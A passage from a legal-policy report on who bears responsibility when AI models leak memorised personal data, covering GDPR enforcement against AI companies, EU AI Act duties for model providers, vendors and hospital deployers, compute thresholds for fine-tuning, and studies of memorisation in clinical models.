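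The roles are hardest to assign when a vendor's fine-tuning brings out text that the developer's model had memorised and suppressed, because neither company decided to disclose it. Under the current GDPR, an authority could hold the developer responsible for the training and the vendor for releasing a product without adequate testing, but it would have to prove both from records that the two companies hold separately. Under the ELI's Article 88d, both companies could be controllers of the output if it recurred, and each would have to act on the patient's request.

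## What data protection authorities have enforced

European authorities have investigated generative AI companies since 2023, but they have issued few formal decisions, and a court has annulled the largest fine. None of the main cases involved a developer, a vendor and a customer disputing which of them had leaked data. These cases are still useful for the hospital's draft letter because they show which failings authorities pursue and which company they hold responsible.

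| Company and authority | Conduct at issue | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italy | Legal basis for training, privacy policy, age checks, unreported data breach | Temporary ban in 2023; €15 million fine in 2024 | Ban ended in 2023; court annulled the fine in March 2026 |
| Luka (Replika), Italy | Legal basis, privacy policy, age checks | Temporary ban in 2023; €5 million fine and compliance order in 2025 | Luka has gone to court |
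| DeepSeek, Italy | Refusal to accept that the GDPR applied, among other suspected breaches | Ban on processing Italian users' data, January 2025 | Still in force in March 2026 |
| Character Technologies, Italy | Privacy notice, late risk assessment, late EU representative, age checks | €158,000 fine | Announced in July 2026 |
| Meta, Ireland | Training on adults' public posts | Agreed pause, June 2024 | Training resumed in May 2025, without formal approval |
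| X, Ireland | Training the Grok model on users' public posts | Court application in 2024; X agreed to stop | New inquiry since 2025 |
| X, Ireland | Sexualised images of real people made with Grok | None yet | Inquiry since February 2026 |
| OpenAI, complaints by noyb | False statements about named people | None yet | Norwegian complaint now with the Irish authority |

### Italy's bans and fines

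The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data protection authority, first acted against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, when it temporarily barred the company from processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a software bug in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's chats. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the investigation to press reports of technical problems that day. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April, subject to conditions. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks within weeks.

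The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI in November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Among other things, it found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it started using personal data.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the Garante's decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. It relied on the one-stop shop, the rule that a company processing data across several member states answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish authority recognised its Irish subsidiary as one in February 2024, more than eight months before the Garante's decision. The court held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland.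 The Garante had sent Ireland the part it considered a continuing breach and kept the breaches it considered finished. The court rejected that distinction because a judge would have to examine the breaches before knowing which authority could rule on them.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis of the judgment, warns that this may leave nobody able to punish the launch of ChatGPT, because the Irish authority's powers depend on OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist until after the conduct ended. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) instead presumes that the Irish authority will take up the allegations, and regards the Italian case as closed "for now". The EDPB opinion on which the court relied supports the law firm's view, since it provides for pending proceedings to continue under the new lead authority. But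 the risk remains until a court upholds an Irish decision on the launch period.

The one-stop shop also complicates the hospital case by splitting it between two regulators, each of which would start with only part of the evidence. Local matters generally stay with the local authority, so the hospital would answer to its own regulator for the draft, while a developer with its main establishment in Ireland would answer to the Irish one for the training.

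Luka, a US company, makes Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend or partner. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the authority restricted the service in February 2023, largely to protect children, and Luka blocked access from Italy. In its final decision, the Garante condemned the privacy policy and age checks as they stood on the day of that order. It gave Luka 30 days to fix the remaining problems, including a cooling-off period that users could evade by using incognito mode. The EDPB gives the fine as €5 million. The Cross-Border Data Forum refers to "One Fine" for the launch of generative AI. This excludes Luka's fine, although that case also concerned conduct in early 2023.

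Luka's case is relevant to memorisation because the company told the Garante that it improved its model with fragments of users' conversations, after removing names, phone numbers and other identifiers and shuffling the fragments. The Hubble experiments showed that removing names does not always hide who is speaking. The Garante did not rule on this and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model, according to its press release.

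The Chinese developer DeepSeek was more defiant. Christakis and Raj (2026) report in *DeepSeek One Year Later* that the company answered the Garante's questions by denying that the GDPR applied to it and removing its app from Italian stores. The Garante found that the website still worked for people in Italy and banned the processing of their data on 30 January 2025, two days after its first letter to the company. In South Korea, DeepSeek made changes and resumed service within ten weeks, which Christakis and Raj attribute partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement. Berlin's authority tried to act through the app stores by sending notices about DeepSeek to Apple and Google.

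In July 2026, the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported the most recent and smallest fine, which the Garante imposed on Character Technologies. The company runs a service where users, including minors, create and chat with fictional characters.

### Negotiations and complaints in Ireland

Many large technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads supervision of their AI training. It has preferred negotiation to fines. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on adults' public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Meta resumed almost a year later, after improving its notices and objection procedure and adding output filters and measures to remove identifying details from the data. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a law firm's summary, reports that the DPC also required changes from LinkedIn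 but has not found either company's processing compliant. A hospital that builds on a Meta model therefore can't cite the DPC's involvement as proof that Meta trained it lawfully.

In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) nevertheless lists a new inquiry into X's use of EU users' data for training. In February 2026 the DPC opened another inquiry, into reports that users could have Grok generate sexualised images of real people, including children. That inquiry covers the legal basis for processing the data, data protection by design, and the duty to assess risks in advance.

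The complaints about false statements began in 2023, when the Polish security researcher Lukasz Olejnik filed one about ChatGPT. noyb followed with a complaint in Austria in April 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes noyb's position that a system that cannot produce accurate results should not generate data about individuals.

In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer. noyb named OpenAI's US company rather than its Irish one, hoping the Norwegian authority would keep the case, but the complaint has gone to Ireland. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that noyb wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory information and fine-tune the model. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, a change noyb links to the product now searching the web when asked about a person.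 The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Holmen still worries that the model has retained the story, which is reasonable because searching the web does not alter the model's parameters.

A less publicised Irish case is more relevant to memorisation. The Data Protection Commission's (DPC) *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) concerns a person who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all their personal data used in training. They complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the complaint to the DPC. OpenAI answered that its training data do not link information to identities and that it has no index for finding everything about one person. It said it could search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, and had found no instance of this person's. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training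 runs. The complainant did not reply when the DPC asked whether they were satisfied, and the DPC treated the matter as settled.

That answer would be of limited use to the patient in the hospital's draft. A search for an email address or record number can find an exact copy, but a fundraising page may contain only a name and an illness. The promised filter also would not change the model that had already memorised the page. There is no mention in the DPC's record of an independent check of what OpenAI could search for. Because the newspapers have accused OpenAI of hiding its search tools, a regulator should ask to see them before accepting such an answer, although finding a known article is easier than finding every mention of a person.

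### Which role the companies were in

In most of these cases one company both trained the model and ran the service, so the authority did not need to decide which role had caused the breach. This was true of OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and of Luka, which told the Garante that it designed its own models. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which the Canadian regulators published under their own laws, also concerned a company in both roles.

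X is a partial exception because the DPC's inquiries concern the company that runs the social network in Europe, while a sister company, xAI, developed Grok. The February 2026 inquiry could therefore lead to a ruling on what a deployer must do about another company's model. The ruling would be of limited use to a hospital, though, because a sister company can obtain test results and changes to the model that an ordinary customer cannot.

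As reported, the Character.AI fine did not depend on who trained the model either. Any company offering the same service with a bought model would have needed a clear privacy notice, a timely risk assessment, an EU representative if it had no EU establishment, and suitable protection for children.

Of the five groups of breaches in the Garante's OpenAI decision, only the missing legal basis concerned training alone. The unreported breach, the missing age checks and the failure to run an earlier information campaign came from running ChatGPT, and the privacy policy had to cover both training and the service. The Garante's Luka decision dealt with the service and left training for later. So although these companies were developers, the Garante mostly penalised them for failings that a separate deployer could also commit. The main disputes about training either went to negotiation (Meta, LinkedIn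 and X) or remain open.

Deployers can also face enforcement. Large chatbots attract press coverage and complaints from many countries, whereas a regional authority's case against a hospital might never become public. In 2025 the DPC concluded 2,569 cases through complaint-handling and reached final decisions in only four large-scale inquiries. Authorities have also punished organisations for using someone else's AI outside the generative field. In 2021 the Swedish authority fined the national police for using Clearview AI's facial recognition service, under the law on police data rather than the GDPR. Hospitals also face investigation. The DPC's 2025 inquiries include one into the physical security of children's health records at a Dublin hospital.

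### Why none of the cases proves a memorised leak

The alleged violations concern legal basis, transparency, age checks, late paperwork, security and transfers of data to China. None of the decisions found that a model had reproduced someone's details from its training data. The data breach behind the OpenAI case came from a bug in the software around the model, and the images made with Grok are newly generated, although they depict real people.

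The accuracy principle has led to less enforcement than the number of complaints suggests. Chiara (2025) lists it among the breaches in the Garante's OpenAI decision, but the Rome court does not. The continuing breach that the Garante referred to Ireland was probably the accuracy one. If so, no authority has yet fined a company for what a chatbot said about a real person.

False statements are still much easier to complain about than leaks. Holmen needed only the output and the facts of his own life. A patient whose real diagnosis appears in a stranger's letter must show that the text came from the training data, which only the vendor or the developer can search. The diagnosis is correct, so the accuracy principle doesn't help the patient, and the complaint would have to rest on the legal basis, the stricter rules for health data or security.

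Holmen's case may involve a leak that nobody has investigated. ChatGPT mixed the invented crimes with correct details of his life, including the number and sex of his children. It might have memorised these details from a web page or guessed them, since many families fit the same description. Testing which happened requires access to OpenAI's data and parameters, which Holmen cannot demand but the DPC could.

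Leaks may also be reported to authorities as other kinds of breach. The DPC received 6,521 breach notifications in 2025, half of them caused by correspondence sent to the wrong recipient. If the hospital sent out its letter with a stranger's diagnosis in it, it might well report the leak as a clerical error of this kind. The authority would learn that a model was involved only if the hospital had kept the prompt and thought to check it. Authorities would see such cases if the notification form asked whether an AI system had drafted the document.

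### What an order can do to a model

Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority order a company to make its processing lawful, erase data, or stop processing temporarily or permanently. An authority can use these powers without issuing a fine, and so far they have had more effect than fines. The Rome judgment is also less of an obstacle to them when people urgently need protection, because Article 66 still lets an authority outside the lead country take provisional measures.

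The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 goes further by accepting that, where a company has trained on data unlawfully, authorities may order it to erase the data concerned or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. Authorities can also consider whether the company could fix the fault by retraining. None of the orders and agreements described here went that far. They stopped a service, stopped the use of certain data for training, or required changes to notices and age checks, and OpenAI's promise to filter one person's data applied only to later models.

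In the hospital case, an authority could reasonably order the vendor to delete a leaked letter from its notes and repeat the fine-tuning. Ordering the developer to retrain its base model would be hard to justify for one patient, but would be easier to justify if the developer had collected medical fundraising sites in bulk.

Withdrawing a hosted model hurts many organisations that had no part in its training. Suppose 50 hospitals each use the assistant to draft 40 letters a day, and a doctor needs ten more minutes to write each letter without it. During a four-week suspension, doctors would spend about 9,300 extra hours writing letters, while the developer would lose four weeks of fees from the hospitals. The hospitals would also have to find and test a replacement, and the vendor would have to repeat its fine-tuning on another model.

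The GDPR does not make the developer reimburse its customers for losses caused by an order against it, so their contracts largely decide who pays. It also does not clearly let customers challenge the order. Article 78 lets a person or organisation go to court against a binding decision that concerns it, but a hospital would have to persuade the judge that an order addressed to the developer concerns the hospital too. An authority can reduce the damage by setting a deadline for a repaired version and requiring an output filter in the meantime. The Garante similarly gave Luka 30 days to fix its remaining faults while the service continued. This approach works only if someone has identified the leaked passage for the filter to block.

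When a model's weights are open, an order against the developer leaves the downloaded copies running, so the hospitals keep their assistant and the memorised passage stays in it. To remove it, authorities would have to address each hospital separately, and the hospitals would bear the cost of replacing a model whose training they did not control. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, but the Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an order against two Chinese companies and their processing of Italian users' data. A hospital in Milan that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own servers is outside that order, although its copy contains whatever the original memorised.

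## Assigning duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties according to an organisation's place in the supply of a product, whereas the GDPR assigns them according to its influence over the use of personal data. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In the hospital case, the developer is the provider of the base model, the vendor is the provider of the letter-drafting assistant, and the hospital is a deployer.

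The Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build from them. Most of the rules for systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk. The rules for models contain very little about leaked personal data. Those for high-risk systems contain more, but they probably don't apply to a plain letter-drafting assistant.

### What every developer of a general-purpose model owes

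The model rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and fit into many products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test. The model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text, and its training must have taken more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. For a typical language model, the training compute is roughly

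C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so it counts. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission enforces these rules and will follow its own reading.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build the models into their products, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) supplies a form for the documentation. According to the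 European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, providers should give downstream companies their part without being asked, while the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, has to request its part.

The Act's list of information for downstream companies includes the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated them, but not the results of a memorisation test. A vendor may therefore know that the developer filtered its web data but not how many names and illnesses remained.

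A vendor that downloads a model may not receive documentation from its developer, because the documentation duties do not apply to models under a free and open-source licence unless they are among the most capable. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. Some open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption, since the Commission excludes licences that require extra permission above a certain number of monthly users, as Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 does. Still, a vendor that chooses a small, truly open model has no right to documentation, even though the developer is least able to help later under this arrangement.

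The public summary is the only one of these documents that a patient can read. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) suggests that it may help people exercise their data protection rights. If the developer scraped the fundraising page in variant A itself, it must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content, though a smaller company can list fewer. A large fundraising platform might appear there, but a parish newsletter almost certainly would not. If the developer took the page from a public collection such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, it names and links the collection and need not list its domains. An investigator with enough computing power could then search the collection, which is more useful than a list of domains.

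If the summary listed the domain, that would show only that the developer took something from that site. For unlisted domains, the notice recommends that developers answer requests from people with a legitimate interest, but answering is voluntary and the recommendation concerns protected works. The AI Office can check whether a developer completed the template properly, but does not check whether a particular document was in the training data. The summary also omits documents that an assistant fetches while running, so it cannot help with variant C.

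### Safeguards for copyright but not for personal data

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) commits signatories to taking proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. This commitment applies whether the developer runs the model in its own product or supplies it to another company. Signatories must also give copyright holders a contact point and act on their complaints within a reasonable time.

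Neither commitment has an equivalent for personal data. The Code lets a novelist complain to the developer when a model reproduces a chapter of their book, but it gives a patient no such route when a model reveals their diagnosis. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy only on copyright and related rights, although Teichmann describes it as requiring one on EU data law.

The legislators added a duty to the AI Act to help enforce copyright law, even though copyright already has its own directives. This difference is therefore hard to defend on the grounds that the GDPR already protects personal data and the AI Act leaves the GDPR untouched.

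An earlier draft of the GPAI Code of Practice came closer to protecting patients. *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, describes how the drafts changed. The first called for safeguards in downstream systems, and the second called for developers to prevent outputs too similar to protected works. The third addressed memorisation in the model itself. The experts then dropped that measure, reportedly because "memorisation" is a technical term with no legal definition, and returned to safeguards on outputs.

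COMMUNIA had welcomed the memorisation measure because it considers output filters a danger to users' rights. The measure would also have helped patients, because methods that reduce memorisation during training, such as deleting duplicates, work on medical histories as well as novels. A developer that only has to block protected works can use a filter that lists those works, which does not protect patients' data.

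The copyright commitment might protect a few patients by accident. Copyright probably covers the relative's fundraising appeal, so the relative could complain if a model reproduced it at length. A draft letter that contains only the patient's name and illness copies too little to infringe.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter model described earlier is far below that threshold, but a 400-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would exceed it, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

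It is doubtful whether leaks of personal data count as a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists four risks that signatories must always address: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Privacy and personal data appear only among the examples that signatories use to identify other risks. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights organisation CDT, criticised an earlier version for making such risks optional. Recital 110 of the Act, however, mentions harm to privacy.

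The Code also requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Memorisation isn't, since Wei and colleagues found it in models with 1 billion parameters. A developer could argue that memorisation is a real problem but belongs outside the systemic-risk rules, and the Code's wording would probably support it. The best counterargument is that larger models can memorise more and reach more people, but the Code treats both only as contributing characteristics.

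The incident rules are more promising. Signatories must report serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. The GDPR is surely such a law, so a model that discloses a patient's diagnosis may cause a reportable incident even though the developer never had to treat leaks as a systemic risk. Later reports must include an analysis of the cause, with the inputs and outputs. The hospital needs this analysis, but the Code requires the developer to send it only to the authorities.

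### Whether a letter-drafting assistant is high-risk

According to the European Commission's page on its draft classification guidelines, an AI system is high-risk under Article 6 in two situations. The first is when it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under EU product laws such as those on medical devices and must be assessed by an outside body. The second is when its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and policing.

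Writing discharge letters is not on that list. The closest entries are deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services and sorting emergency patients by urgency, and an assistant that only drafts letters does neither. However, the drafting tool could become high-risk if the hospital buys it as part of a suite that also sorts emergency patients. According to *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, an analysis of the draft guidelines by the law firm Osborne Clarke, a complex system may count as a single system, in which case one listed function makes all of it high-risk.

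Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use from the high-risk category, for example because they only prepare material for a human decision. A drafting tool with no listed use doesn't need this exemption, though its vendor may assume it does. The difference matters because a company that relies on the exemption must still document its assessment and register the system in a public database, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

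The medical device route is harder to judge. EU device law covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, and software that informs such decisions generally needs an outside assessment. An assistant that arranges a doctor's notes into a letter is more like a word processor, while one that proposes a diagnosis or recommends a change of medication is much more likely to be a device. An assistant that decides which findings to mention falls in between, because the next doctor will rely on that choice.

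The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that systems used only for purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. This helps a vendor whose drafting tool is part of another device, but not a vendor whose software is itself a device.

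The classification depends largely on the vendor's stated purpose, so a hospital should read the vendor's instructions and advertising before assuming that a tool is low-risk. The Commission's interpretation for both Annex III and medical devices was still in draft when it published three sets of guidelines on 19 May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

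If the assistant is not high-risk, the hospital's only general duty under the Act is to support its staff's understanding of AI. *The Deployment of an AI System*, from the training text *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection*, notes that the Act's fines do not cover this duty. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the 2026 amendments softened it. The duty could still be useful, because a doctor who knows that a stray name may belong to a real patient is more likely to save the prompt and report the draft than to just delete the sentence.

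### What the high-risk rules would require

If the vendor's assistant also recommends follow-up treatment and is a high-risk medical device, Article 9 requires the vendor to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it has set in advance. Memorisation is a foreseeable risk of training on clinical notes. Article 9 is probably the most useful rule in the Act for preventing leaks, because a vendor that must state an acceptable probability of leakage cannot rely on a hundred test letters that happen to contain no leaked data.

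Article 10, on data governance, requires the vendor to know where its training data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. The data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. None of this requires the vendor to remove names, so a collection of accurate, representative and fully identifiable letters could satisfy the quality criteria and still produce a model that leaks.

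The 2026 amendments could make this worse by letting more companies process health data and other special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The safeguards include prompt deletion and limits on sharing. A vendor that corrects a bias by training on patients' records can delete the records afterwards, but the model may have memorised some of them.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against "confidentiality attacks", which include attempts to extract training data. This requirement fits the hospital case badly, because a doctor who asks for an ordinary letter is not attacking the system. The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to internal errors and faults, which fits an accidental leak better.

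The vendor cannot do all of this alone because it has never seen the developer's web data. Article 25(4) requires a high-risk provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. A vendor could use this to demand memorisation tests on the base model and the fine-tuned version, at least from a developer it has a contract with. The provision exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. It is hard to see how the duty would work for a model that the vendor downloaded without a contract.

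Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs under the hospital's control for at least six months. If the hospital finds a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor and then the authorities. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, the hospital must also stop using it.

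The deployer's report to the vendor fills the gap that the GDPR leaves between separate controllers. The vendor then reports serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days. For medical devices, the AI Act limits these reports to breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, because device law already covers physical harm. A leaked diagnosis is one of the few events that the vendor of a medical device must still report under the Act.

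### When a vendor or hospital becomes a provider

The vendor is the assistant's provider from the day of sale. A hospital that builds its own assistant from a downloaded model and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer. Under Article 25, a hospital that starts in another role becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. If doctors started using the letter-drafting assistant to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the hospital would take over the provider's duties. The vendor would have to help by providing information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

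A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. The amount of computing used for the modification does not matter. If a hospital fine-tunes a high-risk assistant on a few thousand of its own letters and the new version starts to leak names, the change could be substantial.

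The Commission uses a different rule for models. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Take the model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. A vendor fine-tunes it on 100,000 clinical notes of 2,000 tokens each and goes through them three times:

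| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| One third of that | 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Tokens in fine-tuning | 100,000 × 2,000 × 3 | 6 × 10⁸ tokens |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁸) | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The fine-tuning is about 8,300 times too small to reach the threshold. The vendor would need about 830 million notes to reach it. The Commission wants estimates to be accurate to within 30%, but even a hundredfold error would not change the result here. The number of parameters cancels out when both runs train the same model, so a larger model gives the same result if its original training data were the same size.

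If the vendor does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. The vendor's run would still use less than a thousandth of the lower threshold. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accordingly expects fine-tuners to become model providers only in exceptional circumstances. Those that do must document and summarise only their own modification, although a company that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model also takes on the Article 55 duties.

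Compute is a poor measure of how much a model leaks, though a reasonable one of how much its abilities have changed, because brief fine-tuning on a small collection of notes can cause a leak. The compute threshold therefore exempts the vendor from publishing a summary of its fine-tuning data in the case where outsiders would most want one.

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, proposes combining the compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. Under this test, a vendor that trains on identifiable clinical notes could become a model provider regardless of compute. That would assign the duty better, but the rule would be less predictable for small companies, which can calculate FLOP more easily than they can predict harm.

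Their proposal for tracing faults is less convincing for leaks. They suggest keeping the base model and consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the modification if the base model behaves well under standard tests. But fine-tuning can bring back text that the base model had memorised, so the vendor could be blamed for leaking a page that the developer collected.

Two other rules can change who the provider is, even without fine-tuning on that scale. When a vendor fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, the guidelines suggest that control over the weights may decide who made the modification. Because the host never hands over the weights, the fine-tuned model might count as a further version of the developer's own model, for which the developer remains responsible. The second rule applies when a developer outside the EU has clearly forbidden the use of its model on the EU market.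 If a vendor outside the EU builds that model into a product that it sells to EU hospitals, the vendor becomes the model's provider even if it doesn't modify the model.

### Dates, enforcement and penalties

The 2026 amendments entered into force on 27 July and postponed most of the high-risk rules. The dates that matter for a leak are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
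| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems on the Annex III list |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

Even after 2027, providers of older models need not retrain them or make them unlearn data if this is impossible, if information about the training data is missing, or if recovering that information would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify any such case. This relief applies only under the AI Act, so a data protection authority could still order erasure under the GDPR.

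According to Orrick, high-risk systems already on the market when their rules start to apply are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that discovers a leak in an exempt system might hesitate to repeat its fine-tuning for fear of losing the exemption. Removing one letter from the training data should not count as a substantial modification, but a vendor's lawyers may want written confirmation.

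The AI Office can demand information from model providers, evaluate their models and require them to withdraw a model. It could therefore test a hosted model for memorised patient data far more thoroughly than a hospital can. But its job is to enforce the Act, which imposes no duty to keep personal data out of most models' outputs. National authorities supervise most AI systems. Since the amendments, the AI Office also supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider or a company in the same group made the underlying model.

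A model provider faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to providers and deployers that breach the high-risk rules. For small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones, the cap under the high-risk rules is the lower of the two figures. A vendor with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000. Each member state decides whether authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital may face a fine in one country but not in another.

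None of this money goes to the patient. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, and a vendor can complain to the AI Office about the provider of its model, but the Act gives an injured person no claim for compensation, so the patient has to rely on the GDPR, product liability or national law.

### Variants A and B

The table sets out the duties that could help with a leak in the hospital case.

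| Party | Whatever the assistant's classification | Only if the assistant is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Copyright policy and public training summary; documentation for the vendor, unless the model is free and open-source; risk assessment and incident reports for a systemic-risk model | Written agreement with the vendor on information and technical access |
| Vendor | Support for staff understanding of AI | Risk management, data governance, security, logging and incident reports |
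| Hospital | Support for staff understanding of AI | Following instructions, human oversight, monitoring, keeping logs and reporting incidents |

In variant A, the developer can comply fully with Article 53 even if its model contains the fundraising page. It might disclose in the summary that it scraped the site and tell the vendor in the documentation that it filtered its data. If the model is one of the most capable and the developer receives the hospital's report, the developer may have to report the leak as an incident. The Act requires the vendor to search for text memorised by the developer's model only if the assistant is high-risk, and the vendor then needs the developer's help.

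In variant B, the vendor's duties depend on how its assistant is classified. The vendor chose the clinical notes, trained on them and can repeat the training at little cost, but its fine-tuning is thousands of times too small to make it a model provider. If the assistant only drafts letters, the Act does not require the vendor to test for leaks or tell anyone what was in the notes. If the assistant also recommends treatment, the patient's name is no more likely to appear in its output, but from August 2028 the vendor must assess the risk, document the origin of the notes and act on reports from hospitals.

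## When the leaked data are medical records

Responsibility for leaked clinical notes differs from responsibility for leaked web pages because a hospital's staff wrote the notes and someone there decided to share them. If the hospital uses an assistant that a vendor trained on those notes, it is both the deployer and the source of the data. It could have kept any patient's record out of the training data, but it has far less control over the web pages the developer used.

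Clinical notes are unusually repetitive because doctors often copy yesterday's note into today's. A patient's history may appear a dozen times in slightly different versions, which makes a model more likely to memorise it. The hospital can remove these copies before it shares the notes, and it knows which of its patients have unusual illnesses.

### Experiments on clinical models

The first experiments were reassuring. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, studied BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words and does not normally write text. They trained it on MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records from Boston, after inserting invented names where the database's curators had removed the real ones. They then gave the model the names of 27,906 patients, one at a time, and had it rank each patient's possible illnesses.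 The standard model had an AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. Ranking illnesses by frequency alone scored 0.93. Adding the patient's name to every sentence of the training notes barely improved the model's score.

Lehman's team cautioned that models built to write text might leak more, and later work supports this. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, which reported the 3,192 identifiers, also tested how much of a record a model needs to see before it continues with the real text. Researchers at Yale had fine-tuned the model on 10,000 inpatient records to suggest diagnoses. They gave it the opening of a record and looked for copied runs of 30 tokens in its output.

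| Length of the opening | Copying rate before fine-tuning | Copying rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The original model had presumably never seen these private records, so its 7.24% probably consists of stock phrases and text repeated from the prompt. The remaining 21 percentage points are a better estimate of what fine-tuning added.

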